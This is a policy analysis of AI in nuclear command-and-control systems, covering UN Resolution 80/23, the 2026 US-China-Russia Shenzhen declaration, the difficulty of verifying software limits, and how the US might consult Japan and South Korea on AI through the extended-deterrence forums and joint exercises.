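Countries without nuclear weapons have asked for more. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 (*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025), which calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution is much broader than the 2024 US-China pledge because it covers these systems as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its preamble lists dangers such as fabricated AI outputs, automation bias and shorter response times.

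The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Governments would report on their safeguards voluntarily, and only as far as national security allowed. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, and this one includes no means of checking compliance. It does not cover conventional weapons.

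The UN General Assembly recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The Western opposition to resolution 80/23 seems to be more about who sets the rules than about human control. The resolution's demands are close to a British and French policy that it quotes, of keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States opposed a wider resolution on military AI in the same session because it risked "creating a global governance regime". According to Pravda.Ru, the nuclear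 powers also found the wording of 80/23 vague enough to restrict military development.

The UN's summary record gives only vote totals for Resolution 80/23, not how Japan and South Korea voted. Voting in favour would have meant supporting a demand that the United States rejected, while abstaining would have meant declining to support human control over weapons that could be used in their region.

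The wider resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to a UN release. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voted against it. Japan and South Korea neither opposed it nor abstained, so both probably voted in favour. The two allies therefore seem willing to differ from the United States on military AI in general.

In 2024 South Korea also hosted an international summit on responsible military AI, which produced a "Blueprint for Action" that includes human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues list the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among the states that endorsed it. China did not endorse it, so the blueprint does little to address the threat that most worries Japan.

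### Closed talks and a failed conference

The NPT recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that these five are holding closed consultations on AI and strategic stability as part of the treaty's review process, without the non-nuclear members. This account is second-hand and comes from a weak source, but Su and colleagues partly support it by citing a published summary of an online expert meeting among the five in June 2024 about AI and nuclear weapons.

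Japan and South Korea can speak at the treaty's review conferences, which are held about every five years and normally decide by consensus. Both belong to the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states that submitted a paper on emerging technologies before the 2026 conference. In it, according to Su and colleagues, the group warned about threats to nuclear command systems from anti-satellite weapons. But the conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, even though, according to Perry World House, its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. This was a setback for allies who want the five to explain their use of AI publicly, because it left them with a closed forum and a non-binding resolution.

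The conference failed for many reasons besides AI. Even a successful one might not have helped much, because a text that all the nuclear powers could accept would probably have repeated the narrow pledge about launch decisions.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met for roughly 70 minutes on 19 November 2026, according to Japan Today's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. It was the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Trump had wanted to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons, and New START had expired nine months earlier.

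The resulting document, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, three of which concern UN reform, fuel supplies and limits on international courts. In the fourth, the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI, North Korea or any ally.

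The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and announces no arms control negotiations. Putin acknowledged that its goals were not ambitious and said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

All five recognized nuclear powers had already used the sentence about nuclear war in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and threatened nuclear use during the war, so the three leaders' repetition of the sentence gives the allies little reason to feel safer.

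The promised dialogue could matter more. China has consistently refused to join three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, still calls such negotiations neither fair nor realistic. Talks on nuclear risks would not require China to accept a limit on warheads. AI in warning systems would be an obvious subject, though no government has confirmed that it will be on the agenda.

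### Reactions in Tokyo and Seoul

Prime Minister Takaichi sought a meeting with Trump in Manila before the summit but did not get one. He phoned her from his plane afterwards and briefed her on the talks for about 20 minutes, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump briefs Japan's Takaichi on summit with China's Xi, Russia's Putin*. Japan's foreign ministry called the briefing detailed, but it came after the three leaders had published their declaration.

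One person in the Japanese government told Jiji Press it was a relief that nothing major appeared to have been decided. The title of Jiji's English report, *Japan Wary of U.S., Russia, China Holding Regular Summits* (2026), indicates a larger concern that the three-way format could become permanent. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has already said that the three countries will continue to coordinate at the working level.

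Japanese officials also disliked the leaders' references to the Second World War, which Japan lost. Xi recalled that the three countries had fought fascism side by side, and Putin said that their status as victors bound them together. A senior official told Jiji that Tokyo could not overlook China and Russia promoting such a framework. Japan also differed with Washington over the declaration's criticism of the International Criminal Court, which Japan supports.

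Before the leaders met, South Korea's presidential office said it wanted the country's views to be "sufficiently reflected" in any discussion that directly affected it, according to The Korea Times' *Lee arrives in Shenzhen for APEC summit* (2026). Vice Foreign Minister Park Yoon-joo said the leaders might well discuss Korea. He also said North Korea was in a considerably stronger strategic position because of its ties with Russia, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea closely watching possible US-China-Russia summit* (2026).

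A South Korean presidential official quoted in *Seoul closely watches how Korean Peninsula issues may be handled* (Yi Whan-woo, 2026) accepted that South Korea would not take part in the talks. The official said observers doubted that Shenzhen would become a second Yalta, the 1945 conference where the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled much of the postwar order without the countries concerned. On 20 November Trump told reporters that the three leaders had discussed "confronting dangers" on the Korean peninsula (The Korea Times, *Trump says 'confronting dangers on Korean Peninsula' discussed at 3-way summit*, 2026).

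These reactions are about exclusion, and none of the officials mentioned AI. But the allies would also be excluded from the promised dialogue if it turned to software.

### Why software limits are hard to verify

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads, and satellites could watch for new silos between visits. A program that recommends targets is not visible to satellites, and engineers can copy it, rename it or install it on a network that also does permitted work.

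Suppose a country has 200 computers in its command centres and runs a banned program on five of them. Inspectors who checked 20 at random would have about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. That chance would be a useful deterrent if the program, like a missile silo, could not be moved. But operators could delete the program when the inspectors landed and reinstall it after they left, which would reduce the chance to close to zero.

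Cryptography solves part of the problem. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. A government could give inspectors the hash of an approved program and let them confirm that a computer was running that version, without revealing the program. But the hash would not show what the program does, or whether officers would use a different computer in a crisis. A routine security update would also change the hash and look like a violation.

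Human control is even harder to inspect because it depends on what a person knows and does under pressure. Records might show that an officer took 40 seconds to approve a warning, but not whether the officer examined the evidence or simply trusted the machine.

Pravda.Ru describes proposals that rely on hardware instead. Intelligence data would enter a command centre only through a one-way link, and a launch would require two mechanical keys. These limits would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors could in principle check the equipment without reading any code. They would help to rule out a computer launching by itself, which is the danger governments are already least likely to create, but false warnings could still come through the one-way link.

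Perry World House is more hopeful. It argues that AI's rapid progress matters less than how slowly armed forces adopt it, so an agreement reached now could remain relevant for years. Much military AI comes from private companies whose testing standards are partly public, so an agreement could refer to those standards without exposing secret systems.

An agreement can also last without inspections if nobody gains by cheating. No president wants to lose control of nuclear weapons to a faulty program, so a pledge against automated launch needs little enforcement, but it also changes little. A ban on software that tracks mobile missiles would change much more, but each side would have a strong reason to cheat and no good way of catching the other.

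### What the allies could gain or lose

Japan and South Korea would be among the first victims of a nuclear war that began by mistake in Asia, so they have an interest in agreements that make one less likely. In June 2026, Japan asked the United States to talk to China and Russia. A lower risk of nuclear war should also make it easier for an American president to fight for an ally.

An agreement could also make it easier to attack an ally. With the invented figures used earlier, an agreement that cut the risk of nuclear war from 6 to 4.5 per cent would restore the guarantee, but one that cut it from 4.5 to 3 per cent would remove the adversary's reason for caution. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, in which a smaller war can seem safer when nuclear war seems unlikely.

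The paradox applies only to risks that the adversary can see. If American warning software has a fault that Beijing doesn't know about, repairing it benefits Japan without weakening deterrence, because the fault never deterred China. The allies should therefore have few objections to agreements on testing warning software or reporting false alarms, and more reason to look closely at agreements that restrict forces.

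Daryl Kimball proposed several ways to reduce nuclear risks in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, September 2026), including a binding commitment to human control and technical barriers, or "firebreaks", to stop AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. He also suggested agreeing that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A sole-purpose agreement would reduce the danger of miscalculation, but it would also end any American threat to answer a Chinese conventional invasion or a North Korean chemical attack with nuclear weapons. Some officials in Tokyo and Seoul would see that as a weaker guarantee.

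China and Russia would probably ask for more. *Russia, China in warning over return to law of the jungle*, published by The News, reports that they jointly condemned Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, in May 2026. In a joint statement of May 2025, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they rejected the idea that states "and their associations" may seek security at the expense of others. They have also criticized extended deterrence, including arrangements that use allies' bases and conventional forces. South Korea's part in conventional-nuclear integration closely fits that description.

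A limit on AI for tracking missiles would divide the allies. Japan would benefit if the limit made China less likely to launch in haste, but South Korea would lose some protection against the North. Talks on the dialogue's other subject, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, could increase pressure on North Korea, but the three powers might find it easier to agree on restraining South Korea's plans to enrich uranium.

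So far the allies have lost nothing concrete. The pledges are narrow, the Shenzhen declaration doesn't limit any weapon, and American officials still repeat the nuclear guarantee. The fear of a deal made without consulting the allies is about what the dialogue might lead to.

In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union provisionally agreed to remove their medium-range missiles from Europe but let Moscow keep 100 warheads on such missiles in Soviet Asia. Japan objected, and the treaty that the two powers signed in 1987 eliminated the missiles everywhere. Japanese officials could support their objection by pointing to the missiles that would remain within range of Japan, but to object to a limit on AI software, they would first have to know what the software does.

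## Consulting allies about AI in nuclear forces

Japan and South Korea each have a regular forum where they could ask what American nuclear software does. Japan's is the Extended Deterrence Dialogue (EDD), which began in 2010. South Korea's is the Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG), which the American and South Korean presidents announced in the Washington Declaration of April 2023. The latest public statements from both forums do not mention AI.

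### How consultation works now

The EDD brings together military officers and officials from the two countries' foreign and defence ministries, usually twice a year. Its sessions have included visits to military bases and tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis. In December 2024 the two governments added guidelines, whose text is secret. According to the brief public summary, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Guidelines for Extended Deterrence* (2024), they reinforce the existing consultation procedures and cover public messages meant to deter enemies and ways to strengthen American deterrence with the help of Japan's forces.

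The NCG also meets twice a year. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026), Robert Soofer, a deputy assistant secretary at the Pentagon, and Kim Hong-cheol, South Korea's deputy defence minister for policy, co-chaired the June meeting in Seoul. Defence, foreign affairs and intelligence officials from both countries attended. Soofer and Kim signed rules for protecting the information the group uses. Asia Business Daily's *US and South Korea Hold Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting in Seoul* describes these rules as a foundation for sharing more of that information.

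South Korea's 2024 guidelines cover nuclear deterrence and nuclear operations. According to Sohn, they proclaim an "integrated" system in which American nuclear forces and South Korean conventional forces operate as a whole. War on the Rocks describes South Korea's role as involving exercises and training, but notes that no public document defines how much conventional support the country would give a nuclear operation.

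The U.S. Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Fifth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2025) lists the group's training: a Nuclear Deterrence Immersion Course, an NCG Simulation, and tabletop exercises on conventional-nuclear integration. The two delegations judged that this training improves the allies' joint decision-making.

Even with consultation, only the American president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. In the Washington Declaration, the United States promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea on any nuclear use on the peninsula, but it did not promise to wait for an answer or to follow it. Sohn adds that the United States alone still decides the targets, the order of strikes and the thresholds for escalation, and that allies have had little access to the discussions behind these decisions.

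### NATO's Nuclear Planning Group

The NCG draws on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) but deliberately differs from it. Every NATO member except France belongs to the NPG. Defence ministers attend its meetings in person, whereas the NCG's American chair is several ranks below a minister. The ministers agreed at their June 2026 meeting to strengthen NATO's capacity for nuclear planning, according to Reuters' *NATO says it agrees to modernise nuclear capabilities* (2026).

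The difference goes back to the 1950s. Creedon writes that President Eisenhower moved nuclear weapons to Europe and let some allies prepare to carry them on their own aircraft in a war. Some members of Congress feared that the United States would lose control of the weapons. In Asia, allied forces never had a delivery role, so the deployments there caused less controversy, and allied officers had less reason to take part in planning.

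When Washington and Seoul set up an earlier committee on extended deterrence, the American arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis welcomed the idea in *Extended Deterrence Policy Committee* (2010) but asked what its members would talk about. NATO governments had nuclear operations of their own to discuss, while Japanese and South Korean forces would play no part in using nuclear weapons.

NATO's arrangement gives some allies practical influence. The United States keeps custody of the bombs in peacetime. In a war, according to War on the Rocks, the NPG would give political approval, the president would authorize the release, and allied pilots would fly the mission. The Netherlands formally assigned its F-35A fighters to this role in June 2024. A Dutch government that doubted an American warning could therefore ground its pilots, but it could not stop the United States from using other weapons.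 Japan and South Korea have no such role and could withhold only their conventional forces, bases and data.

Even NATO members have no guarantee that the United States would consult them before using nuclear weapons. Under guidelines the alliance adopted in 1962, it would do so only if time and circumstances permitted. A president with ten minutes to decide could therefore follow the guidelines without calling any ally.

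### The dispute over South Korea's nuclear role

South Korean scholars Hanbyeol Sohn and Kyung Suk Lee disagree with Vipin Narang, an American political scientist, over whether Seoul should have a role closer to NATO's. Narang, who co-chaired the NCG in 2024 as a Pentagon official, set out his view on 24 July 2026 at a symposium hosted by South Korea's Strategic Command. Sohn and Lee answered him a month later in War on the Rocks.

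By their account, Narang called the denuclearization of North Korea close to a delusion for now and said that a South Korean bomb would bring long-term pain and risk. That left stronger American deterrence as the "just right" choice. He ruled out bringing American ground-based nuclear weapons back to South Korea, because they might not be fully usable in a war and could distract forces from conventional missions. He also ruled out NATO-style sharing. He preferred the planned nuclear cruise missile, which American crews would fire from American submarines.

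Sohn and Lee reply that Narang treats three decisions as one: whether the United States designates particular weapons for a war in Korea, where it keeps them, and who delivers them. A missile on a submarine could be designated for Korea without coming ashore, and South Korean officers could help plan its use. The Pacific's geography may be a good reason to keep the weapons at sea, but not to keep South Korea out of the planning. Sohn and Lee want the United States to designate weapons for Korea now and plan their targeting jointly with South Korea, and they want the two allies to agree on the conditions for considering a South Korean delivery role later. They also note that Narang has been open to a larger allied role in Europe.

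The two sides are closer on basing than they appear. Sohn and Lee accept that weapons on South Korean soil would be an early target and could make a crisis harder to control. Their case for designation is logical but insufficient, because they concede that the United States could designate a weapon for Korea and still share none of the planning. They also think the drawbacks, such as making it harder to move scarce weapons to another region, may be smaller than people assume, but they don't measure them.

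The same article describes a more radical position from Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press, who argued in Foreign Affairs in 2026 that an "America First" policy conflicts with risking American cities for an ally. They also argued that Washington should support South Korea even if South Korea chooses to get its own nuclear weapons. If they are right, better consultation can't repair the guarantee, even if it covers AI.

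The outcome affects how much South Korea needs to know about AI. In joint targeting, officers from both countries would work out how much explosive power each target requires, how long a weapon would take to arrive and who would do each task. Software could do much of that work, in which case South Korean officers would need to know how American planning tools go wrong. If Narang's view prevails, Seoul could mostly limit its questions to warning systems and software that uses South Korean data.

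### Is AI on the agenda?

The June 2026 statement from the U.S. Department of War lists the NCG's subjects as security and information sharing, consultation in a nuclear crisis, conventional-nuclear integration, exercises and training, strategic messaging, and risk reduction. It does not mention AI, and neither does the group's December 2025 statement or the one that followed the EDD's June 2026 session.

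The NCG's seventh meeting is due in Washington on 7 and 8 December 2026. The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on NK nuclear deterrence* reports the South Korean defence ministry's announcement, which promises only "a range of measures" to strengthen deterrence, without a detailed agenda.

This silence is weak evidence. The statements list broad subjects rather than particular systems, and AI could come up under almost any of those subjects. The group has also just adopted rules to keep its information secret. But the statements are partly meant to reassure the public, and they mention courses and simulations by name, so the allies would have some reason to mention a dedicated programme on AI if they had one. Most likely, AI has no separate place on the agenda, though officials may well have discussed it.

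CNAS recommended in 2025 that the United States consult its allies closely about how AI will shape extended deterrence, covering both nuclear and conventional capabilities. It also recommended developing policy and technical criteria for when people must stay in the loop on every nuclear-related process, and including AI in reviews of the American arsenal. Both steps would produce information that allies need. The paper's executive summary doesn't specify what officials would discuss with allies, so Lewis's question from 2010 also applies to AI.

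### An agenda for talks about AI

No government has published such an agenda. The six subjects in the table follow from the dangers in warning, tracking and targeting, and each requires something different from Washington.

| Subject | What the ally gains | What Washington would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Russian military AI | A check on its own estimates and earlier notice of threats to American forces | Intelligence findings and how sure it is of them |
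| AI in US warning and planning | Knowledge of where a software error could reach the president | Which tasks use AI and who checks the results |
| Time for consultation | A better chance of being heard before a decision | How many minutes different decisions allow |
| Allied data and targeting software | A say in how others use its data, and fewer mistaken targets | How planners use the data, and some sites they want to avoid |
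| Tests and incidents | News of faults before they affect its own forces | Error rates and embarrassing failures |
| Exercises with faulty AI advice | Practice in catching mistakes together | How American officers behave under pressure |

Talks about Chinese and Russian AI would work best if each government wrote down its estimates before it saw the others'. Suppose Japan put the chance that China could follow an American missile submarine within ten years at 5 per cent, and the United States put it at 20 per cent. The two sides would then know which evidence to compare. If the Americans spoke first, Japanese officials might adopt their figure, because the United States has access to far more intelligence. Both allies could contribute, since Japan closely watches the seas around it and South Korea has studied the North's forces for decades.

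Officials would first have to agree on what their terms mean. Su and colleagues found limited clarity about what states mean by "human in the loop", "human control" and similar phrases. If American officials told their Japanese counterparts that Chinese launch decisions were under human control, the two sides could understand that differently.

The most direct question for an ally is where the United States uses AI in its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Arms Control Association notes that American doctrine requires warning of attacks on allies as well as on the United States, so Tokyo and Seoul have an interest in how well that warning works. But the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and a complete list of their software would be very long, highly secret and soon out of date.

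A workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2025) suggests a shorter method. Its presenters saw little danger in using AI for logistics or for predicting repairs. They also worried less about results that people had time to check than about results that had to support a rapid decision and that nobody could check. Officials could sort American systems the same way, by how quickly someone must act on the output and whether a person can verify it first. Washington would then need to discuss with allies a program that merges satellite and radar tracks during an attack, but not one that predicts engine failures on a bomber. It could explain the first program's task and the checks on it without revealing any code.

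### Finding time to consult

Suppose a president has ten minutes to decide, and staff need six to reach Japan's prime minister on a secure line and two to explain the evidence. The prime minister would have two minutes to give a view. If AI shortened the American assessment by two minutes, the prime minister would have four. If officials had opened the line hours earlier, the prime minister would have eight, even without AI. These times are invented, but the comparison suggests that changing procedures could save more time than adding AI.

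The allies could not open the line for every alarm, because nearly all alarms are false. They would need an earlier trigger, such as North Korea moving launchers out of their tunnels or the United States raising the alert level of its forces. An ally could also record some of its views in advance. Seoul might ask, for example, that its own radars confirm an attack before the United States retaliates for a single explosion at sea. Sohn favours standing protocols for crisis consultation, and both the trigger and the recorded views would fit well in them.

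Washington would have good reason to be careful about telling allies exactly how long a president would have for each decision, because an enemy that learned this could plan an attack around it. The United States could instead tell its allies which kinds of decision leave hours or days, and keep the shortest timetables secret. A response to a strike on South Korea, for example, would probably allow that much time.

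### Data, targets and faults

An ally's data can mislead the United States even when the data are correct. Suppose planners put the chance that North Korea is about to attack at 1 per cent, and they receive a report that is ten times likelier if it is. The odds rise from 1 in 99 against to 10 against 99, which is a chance of about 9 per cent. Now suppose that South Korea receives the same satellite report, summarizes it with its own software and sends the summary back. If an American program treats it as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by ten again:

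100 ÷ (100 + 99) ≈ 50%

One report has been counted twice, although nobody has made a factual error. The remedy is a label that stays with each piece of data and identifies the original sensor, the time, and every program that has altered the data. Both countries would have to use the same labels, and their software would have to block unlabeled reports from being combined.

Rules on targeting software would have to go further. South Korea might ask the United States not to use South Korean data to choose targets for its nuclear weapons without a South Korean officer's knowledge. The United States might ask South Korea to keep certain North Korean communications sites off its software's target lists, because a strike on them could look like an attack on Kim Jong Un. To make that request, American planners would have to reveal which sites they believe belong to North Korea's nuclear command.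 Seoul would have to reveal more about its own strike plans in return.

Washington may have little systematic evidence to share with allies in test reports until it has a standard way to judge the risks of AI in NC3. People at the FAS workshop knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to put more AI into NC3. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* therefore proposes that the Pentagon, Strategic Command and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads write a standard framework.

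Allies would also need details of the tests behind a reassuring result. If an American official told them that a warning program had produced no false alarms in tests, they should ask how many trials there were and how closely those resembled a war in Korea or around Taiwan, with jamming and many conventional missiles in the air.

Incidents need a quicker procedure than tests. The public learned of the false report about the Chinese ship only months later. A reasonable rule would require the United States to notify an ally within days if a software fault corrupted the ally's data or brought American forces close to a clash that could spread to the ally's territory.

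The United States could also brief its allies on its internal fail-safe reviews. APLN's February 2026 *Group Statement* urges nuclear-armed states to hold such reviews, partly because of AI, and points out that they require no treaty or verification. A summary of the findings would show Japan and South Korea whether the reviewers had examined ordinary intelligence tools as well as launch systems.

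### Exercises with faulty AI advice

An exercise would be the easiest place to start, because it could use an invented AI system and reveal nothing about real ones. American and South Korean officers would sit in separate rooms and receive AI summaries of the same crisis. In some runs, the organizers would plant an error, such as an old satellite image with a new date. They would record whether anyone found the error, how long that took, and whether officers called the other room before recommending a strike.

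In some runs, the alarming summaries would need to be correct. Otherwise officers would learn to dismiss every alarming summary, which would be dangerous in a real attack. The organizers could also label data sources for only half the teams, to see whether the labels help.

Full-scale exercises can't supply enough results for that comparison. If teams without labels caught half the errors and teams with labels caught 80 per cent, the organizers would need about 39 runs with labels and 39 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, but the NCG's principals meet only twice a year. Small teams of staff officers could work through cases of about an hour each, and 78 of those would fit into a few weeks. The large exercises could then test how ministers and generals respond to an error that the staff have missed.

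The NCG is a convenient place to propose this because it already runs a simulation and approves its activities six months at a time. Its principals agreed in June to report to the two defence ministers at their annual meeting. Bahk reports that officials first expected that meeting in October 2026, but that the ministers later settled on early 2027. Ministers may therefore be slow to endorse a new subject, but a small exercise could probably begin without their endorsement.

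### Secrecy, alarm and the question of a veto

American officials will worry about leaks, which become more likely as more people have access. If each person with access had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent with ten people and 22 per cent with fifty. The NCG's new security rules reduce the risk, but keeping the group small would reduce it more. Allies have reason to worry too, because in 2023 an American airman posted secret documents online, some of which described private discussions among South Korean officials.

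A leaked software fault can be worse than a leaked warhead count, because an enemy could use it immediately to hide a launch or cause a false alarm. But the fault loses most of its value to an enemy once engineers repair it. Washington could therefore tell an ally at once what a fault might do and wait until after the repair to explain how it worked, unless the ally was using the same software.

Candour could also frighten the allies it is meant to reassure. A Japanese official who had never thought about errors in American warning software might leave the meeting with one more reason to doubt the guarantee. This danger is real, and no published experiment has tested it on allied officials. But these officials already read about AI failures in the press, and they learn little there about what the United States has done since. Regular talks would at least tell them about both the failures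 and the US response.

Sohn describes a related problem, drawing on the former Pentagon official Brad Roberts. American officials may judge their forces sufficient to deter North Korea, while South Koreans still find the arrangement unsatisfying. Similarly, an American promise that a human is always in the loop may satisfy engineers and lawyers in Washington but leave Seoul unsure what that human knows.

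Such reassurance can help allies judge from test results whether American software is reliable, but a briefing on classifiers gives them no evidence of a president's willingness to fight. Even the Washington Declaration, a much larger gesture than a briefing, had either a short-lived effect on South Korean opinion or none, depending on the poll.

Some South Koreans will expect more than information. Sohn writes that the core of extended deterrence for Seoul is "joint control" and wants equal consultation rights at every stage, from judging threats to planning forces. No American president is likely to let an ally veto the launch of American weapons or the software that supports it. If officials leave this limit vague, South Koreans could feel betrayed when an American system enters service over their objections.

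The two governments could avoid this by writing down a different right for each subject. An ally would have the right to be informed about American warning software and to comment on it before major changes. It would have the right to refuse only where its own data, forces or territory were involved. The right to refuse is worth having because, although a South Korean refusal to supply data for nuclear targeting would not stop an American strike, it would make planners reconsider a strike that depended on those data.

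### China's reaction

China will object to almost any such talks. According to the Arms Control Association, a Chinese white paper criticized extended deterrence and nuclear sharing, and repeated Beijing's proposal that the five recognized nuclear powers agree not to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese officials could easily present shared targeting software as a form of nuclear sharing.

They already object to the guarantee itself, so a meeting about false alarms would probably add little to their hostility. It would also be easy to defend, since Trump and Xi have endorsed human control over AI, at least in general terms. But joint work on finding Chinese mobile launchers would suggest to Beijing that Japanese and South Korean sensors were becoming part of an American first strike.

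The allies could reduce the damage by separating the two subjects and publishing the general safety rules, such as those on source labels and incident notices. They might also offer these rules to China through the communication channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create. They would still keep the tests and targets secret. China might not believe that the published rules were the full extent of the cooperation, and it would be right if the allies were also sharing tracking software.

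### Two-way or three-way talks

Japan and South Korea would want different things from these talks. Seoul would ask first about North Korean launchers and the risks of South Korean strikes, while Tokyo would spend more time on Chinese tracking of submarines and on warning in a war over Taiwan. They could even disagree about whether a system was desirable, such as American software that tracks mobile missiles.

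The United States has good reason to keep its two existing forums, one with each ally. Bilateral meetings involve fewer people, and an official in Seoul may speak more freely about strike plans when no Japanese official is present. The two allies' 2024 guidelines would also be hard to combine, because South Korea has agreed to support American nuclear operations with its conventional forces and Japan hasn't.

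But some faults would affect both countries at once. The United States, Japan and South Korea have shared warning data on North Korean missiles in real time since December 2023. If an American classifier mistook a satellite launch for an attack, the error could reach Tokyo and Seoul within seconds. If the United States consulted each ally separately, the two sets of talks might deal with the error differently, and neither ally would know what the other had learned.

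The three governments already meet in other settings. Their diplomats held 90 minutes of talks in Tokyo on 12 June 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Japan-U.S.-ROK Trilateral Meeting on North Korea*, 2026). The EDD had ended three days earlier and the NCG had met the day before, so Washington had just discussed deterrence with each ally. The three military chiefs met in July and reaffirmed the importance of three-way cooperation against North Korea and "other regional challenges" (Hwang, *South Korea, US, Japan military chiefs agree to deepen security cooperation*, 2026). Sohn goes further and proposes exercises that link the US-South Korean alliance with US-Japanese arrangements and NATO.

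It would be sensible to divide consultations according to which countries share the data. The three countries would jointly handle source labels, incident notices and faults in the shared warning system, because all of them use it. Targeting, presidential timetables and the safety of submarines would stay bilateral. Some matters would not fit clearly into either group. Japan has no part in South Korea's plan to strike North Korean launchers before they fire, but North Korea might respond to such a strike by attacking American bases in Japan. Tokyo would therefore want to know how often the South Korean software makes mistakes, and Seoul might refuse to say.

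The United States, Japan and South Korea could start with an exercise in which one false warning reaches all three capitals. If Japanese or South Korean officers corrected the American mistake, the exercise would show that the extra channel is useful. It could also reveal that each ally takes the other's alarm as confirmation, a danger that bilateral exercises are poorly designed to detect.
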